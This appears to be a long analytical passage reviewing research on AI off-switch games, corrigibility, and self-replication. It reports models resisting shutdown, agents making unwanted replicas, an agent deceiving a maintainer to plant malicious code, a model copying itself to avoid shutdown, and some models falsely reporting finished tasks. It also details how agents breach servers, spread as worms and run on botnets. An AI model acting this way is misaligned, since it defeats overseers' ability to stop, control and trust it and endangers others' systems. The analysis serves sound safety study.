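With these equal stakes, the robot defers only to a human who is wrong less often than its own best guess. Its best guess is to act, which is wrong 40% of the time, so the human's error rate must be below 40%. If the robot were 95% sure that the action was good, it would defer only to a human with an error rate below 5%. If it were completely certain, it would disable the switch if there were any chance of human error. Overconfidence is therefore dangerous even in a robot whose only goal is to serve the human's interests,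 because it could disable the switch when it is mistaken and people need to stop it.

Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also worked out a case that allows for this, in which the robot's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the best alternative is:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

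π is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, and π′ is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better. E[π′] is the average of π′ over the robot's belief, so it measures how well the human's choices track what is good for them. P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain, and less when it has a strong opinion and the human is likely to overrule it.

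Obedience isn't always desirable, though. Their example is a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Making a robot doubt everything doesn't solve the problem either. They found that a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

Later versions of the game are less encouraging. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that with an imperfectly rational human, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets the human and the AI each see only part of the situation, and proves that the AI can then have an incentive to disable the switch even if the human is perfectly rational. This version is more realistic, because an agent deep in a long task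 will often have seen things its supervisor hasn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and only then decide whether to act.

The game also assumes that the robot's goal is to benefit the human. If training had given the robot a different goal, it would learn nothing useful about how to achieve that goal from the human's decision, so it would have no incentive to defer.

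### Corrigibility and successors

Soares and colleagues wanted a system that would accept correction even if its designers had got its goal wrong. They thought making it uncertain about its goal wouldn't be enough. An agent built to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure which drugs produce the most of it and be willing to learn, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

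Their definition of corrigibility has four parts. The system tolerates or helps with attempts to correct it or turn it off, and it doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to shut it down as it modifies itself or creates new systems, so it may create new agents only if they are corrigible too. This last requirement matters most for self-replication, because people have very little control if a system stops on command but leaves behind copies that don't.

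They then looked for a utility function that would produce this behaviour in a simple case with a shutdown button. One obvious idea is to reward the agent for its normal work if nobody presses the button and for shutting down if somebody does. The difficulty is choosing the size of the shutdown reward.

Suppose normal work is worth 10 to the agent and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. If shutting down is worth 2, the agent's expected value is 6, and it would give up as much as 4 to prevent the press. If shutting down is worth 20, it does better when the button is pressed, so it might misbehave on purpose to get someone to press it. The agent has no preference only if shutting down is worth exactly 10.

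Keeping the two rewards equal requires constant adjustment, because the value of the agent's work changes as it works. Soares and colleagues examined a technique called utility indifference, which corrects the shutdown reward so that the agent always expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. An agent built this way shuts down when somebody presses the button, and it won't give up any reward to make a press more or less likely.

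An indifferent agent also has no incentive to make its successors obey the button. They describe an agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machinery respond to shutdown commands would take slightly more work. Leaving this feature out would make a future shutdown go badly, but the correction compensates the agent for that too, so the agent leaves it out. They proved that the agent prefers the convenient option however little work it saves and however bad the resulting shutdown. The same would apply to copies. An indifferent agent has no incentive to copy itself to escape shutdown, but if copies helped with its work, it would make them and put no effort into giving them an off switch.

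Utility indifference also produces some odd behaviour. Suppose the agent will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It can raise its expected score from 5 to 10 by building an arm that presses the agent's shutdown button on tails. The correction is based on the score the agent expects if the button isn't pressed, and with the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only on heads, when the score is 10.

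Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a version of corrigibility in terms of behaviour, which is easier to test than intentions. In their model, a shutdown counts only if the agent and any agents it created have all stopped. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1. The agent and its subagents stop whenever the human asks.
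- **Vigilance:** The agent makes sure that the human asks for shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping. It can't hide bad news, for example.
- **Caution:** On average, stopping the agent does no net harm. It therefore can't protect itself by becoming indispensable.

They proved that an agent meeting all three does the human no net harm on average. The definition doesn't include a method for training such an agent, and it requires a human who keeps watching the agent.

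Carey and Everitt also reviewed the known methods and found none that worked across all plausible toy examples. One method, causal indifference, gives an agent a reason to avoid creating subagents that ignore shutdown, but no reason to keep the human properly informed. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes building agents whose goal is to be shut down, so that an agent that escaped control would switch itself off rather than harm people. As with the shutdown reward of 20, the agent may manipulate people into pressing the button, though the paper argues that this danger isn't so serious.

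More recently, Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Thorstad objects that this makes agents less useful, because a longer run is often worth having. In one example, the trained agent can collect more coins by extending the game, but it extends the game only about half the time.

These results show that a competent agent won't necessarily stop on command, and that nobody has a general method for guaranteeing that an agent and everything it creates will do so. None of them shows that today's models resist shutdown.

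### Replication without an instruction to replicate

Most replication experiments have told the agent to copy itself, so they provide little evidence about whether it would do so without being told. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead gave agents ordinary operational work and counted the replicas the agents made. The researchers, at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tested 21 models, counting some twice because they ran them with and without step-by-step reasoning. They ran each of the 21 ten times in each of two settings.

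Every agent ran as a service on a cluster, a group of computers managed together, and had permission to change how many replicas of the service were running. In the first setting, the service was overloaded and the agent had to restore it to a healthy state. In the second, an automated process kept removing replicas to save resources, and the agent had to keep the service available. Neither set of instructions mentioned replication. The main measure was the overuse rate, the share of runs in which an agent made more replicas than the task needed.

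| Model | Overuse rate under heavy load | Overuse rate when replicas were disappearing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that over half of the agents showed "a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication". That depends on how often an agent must make too many replicas for the tendency to count as pronounced. Under heavy load, 14 of the 21 agents made too many at least once, but only seven did so in half or more of their runs. When replicas were disappearing, 11 made too many at least once, and eight did so in half or more of their runs.

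The agent's assigned mission explains the second column more simply than a wish to survive does, even for the Claude models, which were so restrained in the first. In the second setting, the agent was told to keep the service running, and adding replicas is the normal way to deal with heavy load. Because the agent was the service, doing the job and surviving required the same actions. Setting up a new, separate group of replicas that the automated process wasn't removing even counted as success in the experiment.

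Many of the extra replicas also look like mistakes. In one run, a small Qwen model increased the wrong service to five replicas and then to ten, while its own service stayed overloaded. In another, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a stable new group, detected that the old one was still shrinking, and built an unnecessary second one. Qwen2.5-72B's zero in the second column doesn't indicate restraint, because in a run that Zhang and colleagues describe, it kept trying to enlarge the group that the process was shrinking. Step-by-step reasoning reduced overuse under heavy load from 100% to 80% in Qwen3-32B and from 70% to 50% in Qwen3-8B. Each drop is only two runs out of ten, but it fits the idea that some agents failed to check whether their last change had worked.

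A variation on the first setting comes closer to testing for a survival motive. Zhang and colleagues told four models not to use any cluster resources, then repeated the test with a warning that failure would lead to shutdown and replacement. If the models had a strong drive to survive, the warning should have made them break the rule more often.

Adding the warning made almost no difference. With the rule alone, o4-mini made replicas in two runs out of ten, and with the warning it did so in three. The other three models did the same with or without the warning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no replicas, Qwen3-32B without reasoning made them in nine runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 made them in all ten. Zhang and colleagues describe a "concerning tendency to disregard constraints when self-preservation is at stake", but in this test the evidence for that is mainly a few runs of o4-mini. The more worrying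 result is that two of the four models mostly ignored the rule even without the warning.

A better test would give agents the same job of protecting a service, but the service would be the agent itself in half of the runs and another program in the rest. If agents made as many extra replicas of the other program as of themselves, self-preservation would not explain the extra replicas.

The replicas were also not fully independent. Replicas of the proprietary models contained only the harness and its settings, and all ran on a cluster that the agent had permission to manage. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models. The study is good evidence that an agent with broad permissions and a vague instruction may make far more copies than anyone wanted, which could be a serious nuisance even if the agent has no motive to survive.

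### Shutdown tests

In an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), which Thorstad reviews, some models interfered with a shutdown that would have interrupted their work. The three most capable did so in 88% to 95% of runs.

Those rates depended heavily on the instructions. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced it to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the three models they tested stopped resisting shutdown when told how to comply, or when told that a more capable system would replace them. A model with a strong survival drive should have resisted more when told it would be replaced. The results fit a model trying to finish its task under conflicting instructions. That is still a safety problem, because operators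 in an emergency may not word their instructions perfectly.

### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, agents being tested at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving the person who maintained it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no resulting harm.

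AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some of the usual safeguards, so the agents hadn't broken out of their test environment. AISI concluded that they did these things to complete the task. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules, but in others it had everything it needed and still went beyond the rules.

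AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) returned to why Mythos 5 pursued the attack. One difficulty is that AISI could not be certain, in its original report, when the model understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it thought it was in a fictional test. If it thought the people were fictional, its actions are weak evidence of whether it would knowingly harm real ones.

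Anthropic has reported four other incidents, all in cybersecurity tests from a single outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it online. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other cases as severe. These incidents are weak evidence about motives, because Claude had reason to treat its actions as simulated.

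None of the four behaviours that AISI considered most significant involved a model copying itself. In the closest case, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing accounts and materials it had set up. Later agents found and used them, so some of its work continued after its run ended.

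## What counts as self-replication, and what tests on supplied machines found

In AISI's exercise, the later agents that used another agent's messages carried on some of its work, but they weren't copies of it. Other cases are harder to classify.

Under the working definition that Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) use in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, an AI system self-replicates if it "autonomously creates a running, separated copy of itself" on a device it can access, and the copy has the same functionality. The copy has to be running, so saving the weights to another disk isn't enough. It also has to keep working if the original stops. Because it can do whatever the original could, it can make further copies.

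### Borderline cases

Someone trying to switch a system off cares more about what is still running after the original stops than about whether it is strictly a copy.

| Case | What is preserved | What people must do besides stopping the original program |
|---|---|---|
| A second process (a separately running program) on the same machine | Weights, harness and task | Stop the second process, or switch off the machine |
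| The same weights running on another machine | Weights, harness and task | Find the other machine and switch it off |
| A proprietary model installs an open-weight model to carry on its task | The task and perhaps the harness, but not the weights | Find the machine running the open-weight model |
| A retrained or redesigned successor | Possibly the goal and most of the abilities | Find the successor, which may behave differently |
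| A goal or message passed to unrelated models | Some text | Block the text, or stop every agent that acts on it |

A second process on the same machine meets the definition, but it is a problem only if the operator stops one process and assumes the system is off. Cutting the machine's power stops both. Pan and colleagues therefore distinguish copies that are only separate processes from copies that have their own software environment or hardware.

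In Palisade's experiments, described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the proprietary models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 couldn't reach their own weights, so the researchers had them install an open-weight Qwen model instead. Anthropic could have withdrawn Claude without affecting the Qwen copies. Stopping whatever Claude had started could also require shutting down those copies, although Qwen, as a weaker model, may not be able to keep it going for long.

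*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model could regard its successor as another self, depending on what it thinks it is, and that this would give it a reason to reproduce itself in the successor instead of following its instructions. For shutdown, though, it matters more whether the successor continues the original's activity. If the successor had dropped the original's goal, it would be a new problem rather than the old system surviving.

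The Palisade paper treats self-spreading messages as a different threat from self-replication. In 2024 Cohen and colleagues demonstrated a piece of text that made AI applications pass it on to other AI applications. Such a message might spread very widely, but it doesn't give any model a new machine to run on. The models already belonged to other people, who could filter the text out or turn their applications off.

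### Duplicating and designing

Part of the worry is that an AI system could make redesigned versions of itself. Duplicating a model only requires copying its files, but making a redesigned version requires deciding what to change and then carrying out the training.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compares several ways a language model could reproduce. Copying the weight file is easy and exact, but it leaves no differences between copies for natural selection to act on. A population of identical copies therefore couldn't evolve to withstand removal as a varied one could, though its members could still learn from experience by keeping notes or rewriting their harnesses.

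To get variation, Hintze built tiny models that could only recite a program. When run, the program trained a new model to recite the same program, and any errors in the recitation became mutations. In one population of 100, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92% over 16 generations, mostly because of two lucky mutations. Selection had made the copying more accurate, which made mutations rarer and left less room for further change.

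Hintze also tried mutating the weights directly. Many populations died out as errors built up, and the survivors improved only slightly at the simple game they were supposed to learn. In 12 populations, a mutation disabled the line of code that caused mutations, and from then on the models copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving.

In a more realistic test, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 600 million weights, as the parent model. It generated text to train a child model that started with random weights. After training on about two billion fragments of text, the child could usually reproduce a working program for making another child, but its advantage over random guessing on a set of benchmarks was only about a third of the parent's. Making the child took about two days on a data-centre chip, whereas copying the parent's file would have been quick and lost nothing.

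So a system trying to survive would do better to copy its weights and fine-tune the copy (train it a little further) than to rebuild itself from scratch. Hintze didn't test this, but other researchers have measured how well AI agents can train models.

In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten leading models acted as agents that each trained the same NVIDIA base model, which could predict text but had not yet been trained to work as an assistant. All ten produced working assistants. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76% of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's own assistant across 12 benchmarks. The agents then had three more days to improve their assistants using people's votes. Eight of the ten assistants rose in people's ratings, but one became more willing to comply with harmful requests. An AI system that modified its own copies might also introduce changes it didn't intend.

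Improving a model that already works seems to be harder. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), agents could change only the training data, and the strongest agent raised scores by an average of 2.3 points across five subjects. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), an analysis of 1,338 attempts by agents to train models, found that agents carried out the training reliably but rarely reconsidered their approach, changing strategy between only 2.1% of successive training runs. A single instruction partway through could raise the result by as much as 17 points over what the agent achieved alone.

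These agents also had a base model and computing power, and none of them was building a better version of itself. The use of AI at AI companies comes closer to that. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026. On a standard exercise where the goal is to speed up the code that trains a small model, Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

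Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents run a whole research project on the open problem of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents recovered 97% of the performance lost through weak supervision, while two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic found that Claude was still much worse than people at choosing goals, and said that AI can't yet design its own successor without help.

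AI therefore already does much of the work of building its successors, but inside a company that supplies direction and enormous computing power. A system running on stolen or borrowed machines would have far fewer resources. For now, any copies it designed would probably be duplicates with a rewritten harness or perhaps some fine-tuning.

### The Fudan experiments

The best-known tests of duplication come from Fudan University in Shanghai. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, which used agents built from two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. The researchers told each agent to replicate itself on "the local device". The agent's folder held its weights, its harness and ready-made scripts for starting them. A trial succeeded if a separate copy of the whole system was running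 at the end.

The Qwen agent succeeded in nine trials out of ten and the Llama agent in five. Neither ever refused. In three trials the Llama agent didn't work out what a copy needed, for example that it had to have a running model behind it. In another failed trial, an agent with a poor grasp of what kept it running shut down its own model server because it suspected the server was interfering with the new one. This ended the agent's own run.

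Pan and colleagues first got an agent to copy itself between two machines on a local network. For safety, they then ran the counted trials on a single isolated machine, so the 50% and 90% success rates measure how often an agent made a second copy on the same machine.

In one variation, they told the agent to pass the replication instruction on to its copy, and both models managed this at least once. In another, they added code that ordered the agent to replicate whenever someone tried to shut it down. The agent did so, and its copy was still running after the original had stopped. Since the order came from the added code, this only shows what a person could set up.

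The 2025 study tested 32 systems on a harder task. Each agent received sign-in details for a service that would give it a second container, an isolated environment that behaves much like a separate computer. The agent had to sign in, transfer its files, install the supporting software and start the copy. The researchers had deliberately left some necessary software off the list of software to install. Both containers were on the same physical server, so cutting its power would still have stopped both copies.

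Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best two, built on Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded seven times each. A Qwen model with about 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded three times. Some passages in the paper give the number of successful systems as nine instead of 11. Ten trials are too few to measure a success rate precisely, and seven successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

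Pan and colleagues then tested Qwen2.5-72B in harder situations. When the target had too little disk space, the agent deleted existing files to make room for itself. In another trial, it read that an upgrade would permanently shut it down, and it copied itself to a new server. Nobody had told it to replicate, but its instructions said to keep the system running during the upgrade. As in Zhang and colleagues' cluster experiments, the assigned job is enough to explain why it copied itself.

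### Is copying one's own files trivial?

Many readers found the Fudan results much less alarming than the title of the first paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. In a 2024 online discussion of the paper, Joseph Miller called replication in this sense "just another programming task that is not especially difficult", and Will Howard pointed out that ordinary computer viruses have long replicated themselves.

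Pan and colleagues reply that the task is "not a simple copy-and-paste". The agent has no list of steps, and it has to get the copy running and responding to requests. In one successful trial, the Mistral Large agent at first couldn't start the new model server because it had guessed wrongly where the right program was. It read the files, realised its mistake, and searched the folder in several ways until it found the program. Of the 32 systems, 21 never succeeded. A system's success rate was also fairly closely related to its model's general ability, as measured by a broad benchmark (a correlation of 0.69).

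The task did require some problem-solving. Unlike a conventional virus, these agents could work around a missing piece of software that nobody had warned them about. But the problems were routine for anyone who looks after servers, and everything the agents needed was either in the folder or easy to install. By 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours, so copying a prepared folder is no longer much of a test for a leading model.

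The more important part of the objection is that the researchers supplied whatever would be hard to get in real life. The agents had access to their own weights and permission to use the target, and nobody was trying to stop them. The Fudan studies are therefore good evidence for premise 3, that a system can make working copies of itself, at least when its weights are open, but they provide hardly any evidence for premise 4, that it can place those copies on machines its operators don't control.

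Pan and colleagues also argue that OpenAI and Google were too optimistic in rating their own models as low risk, but the companies used different tests. OpenAI asked its models to set up a server for another model, Mistral 7B, and to build some of the surrounding software themselves. Pan and colleagues think that copying the whole agent is more dangerous than installing another model, because the copy can go on to replicate. That may be true, but copying the agent can still be easier. An agent that could start its own prepared scripts might have failed OpenAI's test.

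### Testing the separate skills

Self-replication requires several abilities, and a model that can copy a folder may still be unable to pay for a server. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining the weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it running there without people regaining control. It tests these with 20 families of tasks. The institute's summary gives the total number of tasks as 86 in one place and 65 in another. Where possible, the tests use simulations of outside services such as banks and cloud companies.

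Of the seven models tested, the best was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It had a pass@10 score above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine of the 20 when the researchers counted only the hardest version of each. Pass@10 usually means the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, which is much easier than succeeding half the time. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

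pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

This reaches 50% when *p* is only about 6.7%. A model could therefore fail 14 times out of 15 and still score 50%.

Suppose an agent must get through four stages, with a 6.7% chance of success on each attempt. Its chance of completing all four is about 1 in 50,000 if it gets one attempt at each stage, and about 6% if it gets ten. Real stages aren't equally hard or independent, but the example shows why it matters how many times an agent can fail before somebody notices or the money runs out.

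The models were good at tasks with clear interfaces, such as renting a server of the right size or sending cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But they never passed a simulated identity check, which required convincing photographs of a person and a matching document. They also struggled to get weights past more realistic security and to set up copies that would keep running.

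Some of these failures may have had causes other than a lack of ability. Some models said they had finished when they had done nothing, and some noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue. Others skipped parts of a task that seemed unethical.

The researchers designed the tests mainly to provide evidence of inability. If a model can't do all the component tasks, it probably can't replicate on its own. This inference holds only if the tasks cover every route to replication, and they may not. For example, a model that hijacks computers doesn't need to pass the identity check. Passing all the tests also wouldn't show that a model could do everything in sequence without being caught.

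The 2025 scores soon went out of date. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models were better at getting money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping them running. The institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

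### Grading replication and persistence

*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) rates replication on a scale from 0 to 5. Copying a file within a folder is level 0, copying to a neighbouring container is level 2 and copying to a remote machine is level 3. A second scale measures persistence, or how hard a program is to remove. At level 0 the program stops when the one that started it stops, at level 2 the computer restarts it on a schedule, and at level 5 it survives in the hardware or in the software that controls virtual machines. Two scales are useful because a system that makes many short-lived copies is a different problem from one that makes a single copy that nobody can remove.

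Eight models each attempted five tasks and together passed 26 of the 40 attempts. The highest level any model reached on each scale was 2, but no task went above level 2. Three models passed all five tasks, so their limits could be well above that level.

The overall score is harder to interpret, because it also depends on how fast a model works, how few resources it uses and how little attention it draws. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two tasks and tied for first with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed all five. Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed all five but came last. The number of tasks passed is more informative about what a model can do.

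In two of the tasks, a model could pass without making a working copy, by starting or scheduling a harmless program instead. Most of the models were proprietary, and by default each test environment had about one gigabyte of disk space, far too little for the weights of such models. The copies therefore contained program code but no model.

Raizada and colleagues left out acquiring computing power because it was too complicated to simulate. The Fudan researchers had provided the computing power themselves. Palisade's 2026 experiments went further than either by having agents break into the target machine before copying anything to it.

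## Whether AI agents can spread to other computers

Three studies from 2026 come much closer than the Fudan experiments to testing premise 4, that a system can place copies on machines its operators don't control. In two, agents had to break into each machine before putting anything on it. The third was mainly about whether cheap household devices could run a model once it reached them.

All three groups used their own machines and told the agents to spread, so the results are evidence of ability and not of propensity.

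### Breaking into vulnerable servers

In May 2026, Palisade Research tested whether an agent could carry out the whole process alone, from finding a security flaw in a server to leaving a working copy there. The researchers built deliberately vulnerable servers with four kinds of flaw. They told the agent which machine to attack but not what was wrong with it. The agent had to find the flaw, use it to get login details, transfer a model's weights along with its own harness and instructions, and start the model on the new machine.

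| Model running the agent | Weights it installed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 6% to 19% |

Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, had a success rate of only about 5%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 33% in a year. That fits the rapid improvement AISI had seen in its RepliBench tests.

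The results for Claude and GPT, including the 81%, measure how often an agent could break into a server and set up a different model on it. Only the Qwen agents copied themselves, and the better of the two succeeded a third of the time. Min (2026) reported in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that Palisade's researchers said "autonomous AI self-replication is no longer hypothetical". In these tests, that was true of an open-weight model on servers with planted flaws.

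Qwen3.6-27B is newer than the other Qwen model and has less than a quarter as many weights, yet it did better while running on a single data-centre chip. If newer small models keep overtaking older large ones, file size will become less of an obstacle to copying.

A copy could also go on to attack the next server. In one run, an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B started in the United States and left working copies in Canada, Finland and India. Each successful move took about 50 minutes on average. If each move had a 33% chance of success and the agent got one try at each, it would complete three in a row only about 4% of the time. The run is therefore good evidence that an agent can spread through several servers in a row, but not that it can do so reliably.

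Live Science asked outside experts about the study. Jeff Watkins, the chief AI officer of a consultancy, described it as a sequence of fairly standard intrusion tasks, and Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called the result "a worm with a planner attached, not consciousness scaling". They are probably right, but an ordinary intrusion that ends with a working copy is enough for premise 4, which requires neither a new kind of attack nor consciousness.

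The planted flaws are a more serious problem because they make the success rates a poor guide to what would happen on real servers, and Palisade's researchers agree. A real agent would have to find vulnerable machines with powerful enough chips by itself, and the researchers expect good defences to stop most attempts immediately.

### How much file size matters

Casanova-Mazet put the weight file in Palisade's experiment at about 119 gigabytes. Watkins argued that nothing as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could currently replicate, because such a model needs too many resources. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that some of the largest models may have more than 5 trillion weights.

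Transfer time is the file size divided by the connection speed. A good office network might carry 1 gigabit per second, while a home connection might upload at 20 megabits per second.

| Model | File size | At 1 gigabit/s | At 100 megabits/s | At 20 megabits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion weights, one byte each | 5,000 GB | 11 hours | 4.6 days | 23 days |
| The file in Palisade's experiment | 119 GB | 16 minutes | 2.6 hours | 13 hours |
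| 27 billion weights, one byte each | 27 GB | 4 minutes | 36 minutes | 3 hours |
| 8 billion weights, half a byte each | 4 GB | 32 seconds | 5 minutes | 27 minutes |

So Watkins is right about the largest models, which would also need something like a data centre to run on once they were copied. For a model of 27 billion weights, the transfer only causes a delay, though someone monitoring the network could still notice it.

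In reply to such objections, Palisade's researchers argue that today's barriers won't last. Hacking is one of AI's fastest-improving abilities, and they expect open-weight models to catch up with the leading proprietary ones soon. They accept that defences are improving too, and they leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

Watkins is more worried about criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar attacks than about a model moving around the internet on its own. That ranking is reasonable, but the two dangers overlap because a criminal could tell an agent to spread.

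### A worm that works out its own attacks

In 2017 a worm called WannaCry encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. But conventional worms like WannaCry use a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop them by repairing the flaws those attacks exploit. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, asked whether a language model could get around this limit by devising an attack for each computer it encountered.

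Researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the University of Cambridge, built a worm around an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre chip. They released it in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that resembled a company's network. Every machine had at least one planted flaw. The worm ran for seven days without human help, and the researchers repeated the experiment 15 times. Because the worm could rewrite its own code, they checked the machines directly as well as the worm's logs.

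On average, the worm identified the planted flaw on 31.3 of the network's 33 machines, took full control of 23.1 and started a copy of itself on 20.4, or 61.8%. The paper also says the worm took control of 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure seems to be its share of the 31.3 machines whose flaws it had identified. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

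Only 44% of individual attempts to take control succeeded. The worm made up for this by persistence, since different copies kept returning to the same machine. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeded would be:

1 − (1 − 0.44)⁵ ≈ 94%

After a week, the worm controlled only 70% of the machines, so some were probably hard for it to break into every time. In about two thirds of the failures, the worm had chosen a suitable attack but written faulty code. A model better at programming would presumably fail less often.

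Guan and colleagues also tested the worm on three machines with flaws that became public only after the model was trained. The worm could read public information about these flaws, and it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. So if people repaired one flaw, the worm could look for another way in.

### What the worm's copies consisted of

Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with chips that could run the model. A copy on any of the other 28 contained only the harness and had to send its text to a model running elsewhere. So most of the 20.4 copies were not complete replicas in Pan and colleagues' sense, though they could still attack other machines.

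Even on the five, the worm didn't start its own model during the main experiment. Guan and colleagues had 30 chips for all their simulated networks, so every copy shared them. They tested full replication separately on machines with real chips attached, and the worm installed the model and started a complete copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

People had also done much of the hard work in advance. The worm kept making mistakes when installing its own software, so Guan and colleagues built special tools for that step. With the tools, it started a copy on 88% of the machines it had taken over. Guan and colleagues argue that the harness around the model mattered more than the model's raw ability, and that researchers who tested models with simple harnesses had underestimated what the models could do. If so, the danger from an open-weight model can grow after its release, because people can keep improving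 the harness.

The test network was easier to spread through than a real one. Every machine had a flaw, every machine could reach every other, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. If only one machine in 20 had a usable flaw, the worm would spend most of its time on machines it couldn't enter, and the study didn't test how well it would spread under those conditions. On the other hand, Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, and its model wasn't among the best available.

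### Running a model on cheap devices

The Palisade and Toronto copies needed data-centre chips, at least to run the AI model. These chips are far less common than ordinary devices, and their owners have good reason to monitor them. In October, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic investigated whether a self-replicating model could run without them. They ran several experiments, which news reports sometimes describe as one.

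In one experiment, researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, far too little to run the model they chose, a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion weights. They split the model so that each box did part of the calculation and passed its result to the next over a local network. The researchers set this up themselves, so the experiment tested the hardware and not an AI system's ability to spread.

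It worked, at 0.39 tokens per second. A token is one of the fragments of text that a model produces, on average about three quarters of an English word. An answer of 1,000 tokens would take:

1,000 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 2,560 seconds, or about 43 minutes

Agents usually need many replies from their model. Guan and colleagues' worm called its model hundreds of times for each machine it attacked. If an agent needed 200 replies of 500 tokens each to set up one new copy, the TV boxes would take three days to generate them, even if the agent never had to start again. A system generating 50 tokens per second would take about 33 minutes.

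华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes the researchers' estimate of what Kimwolf, a real botnet, could do. Kimwolf consisted largely of such boxes and cheap routers, and had more than 2 million devices at its peak. In groups of 15, these could run about 133,000 copies of the model. The researchers estimated that the copies would together produce 80,000 tokens per second, about as much as 40 of NVIDIA's H100 data-centre chips. At the speed they measured, the total would be 52,000, so they must have assumed somewhat faster groups.

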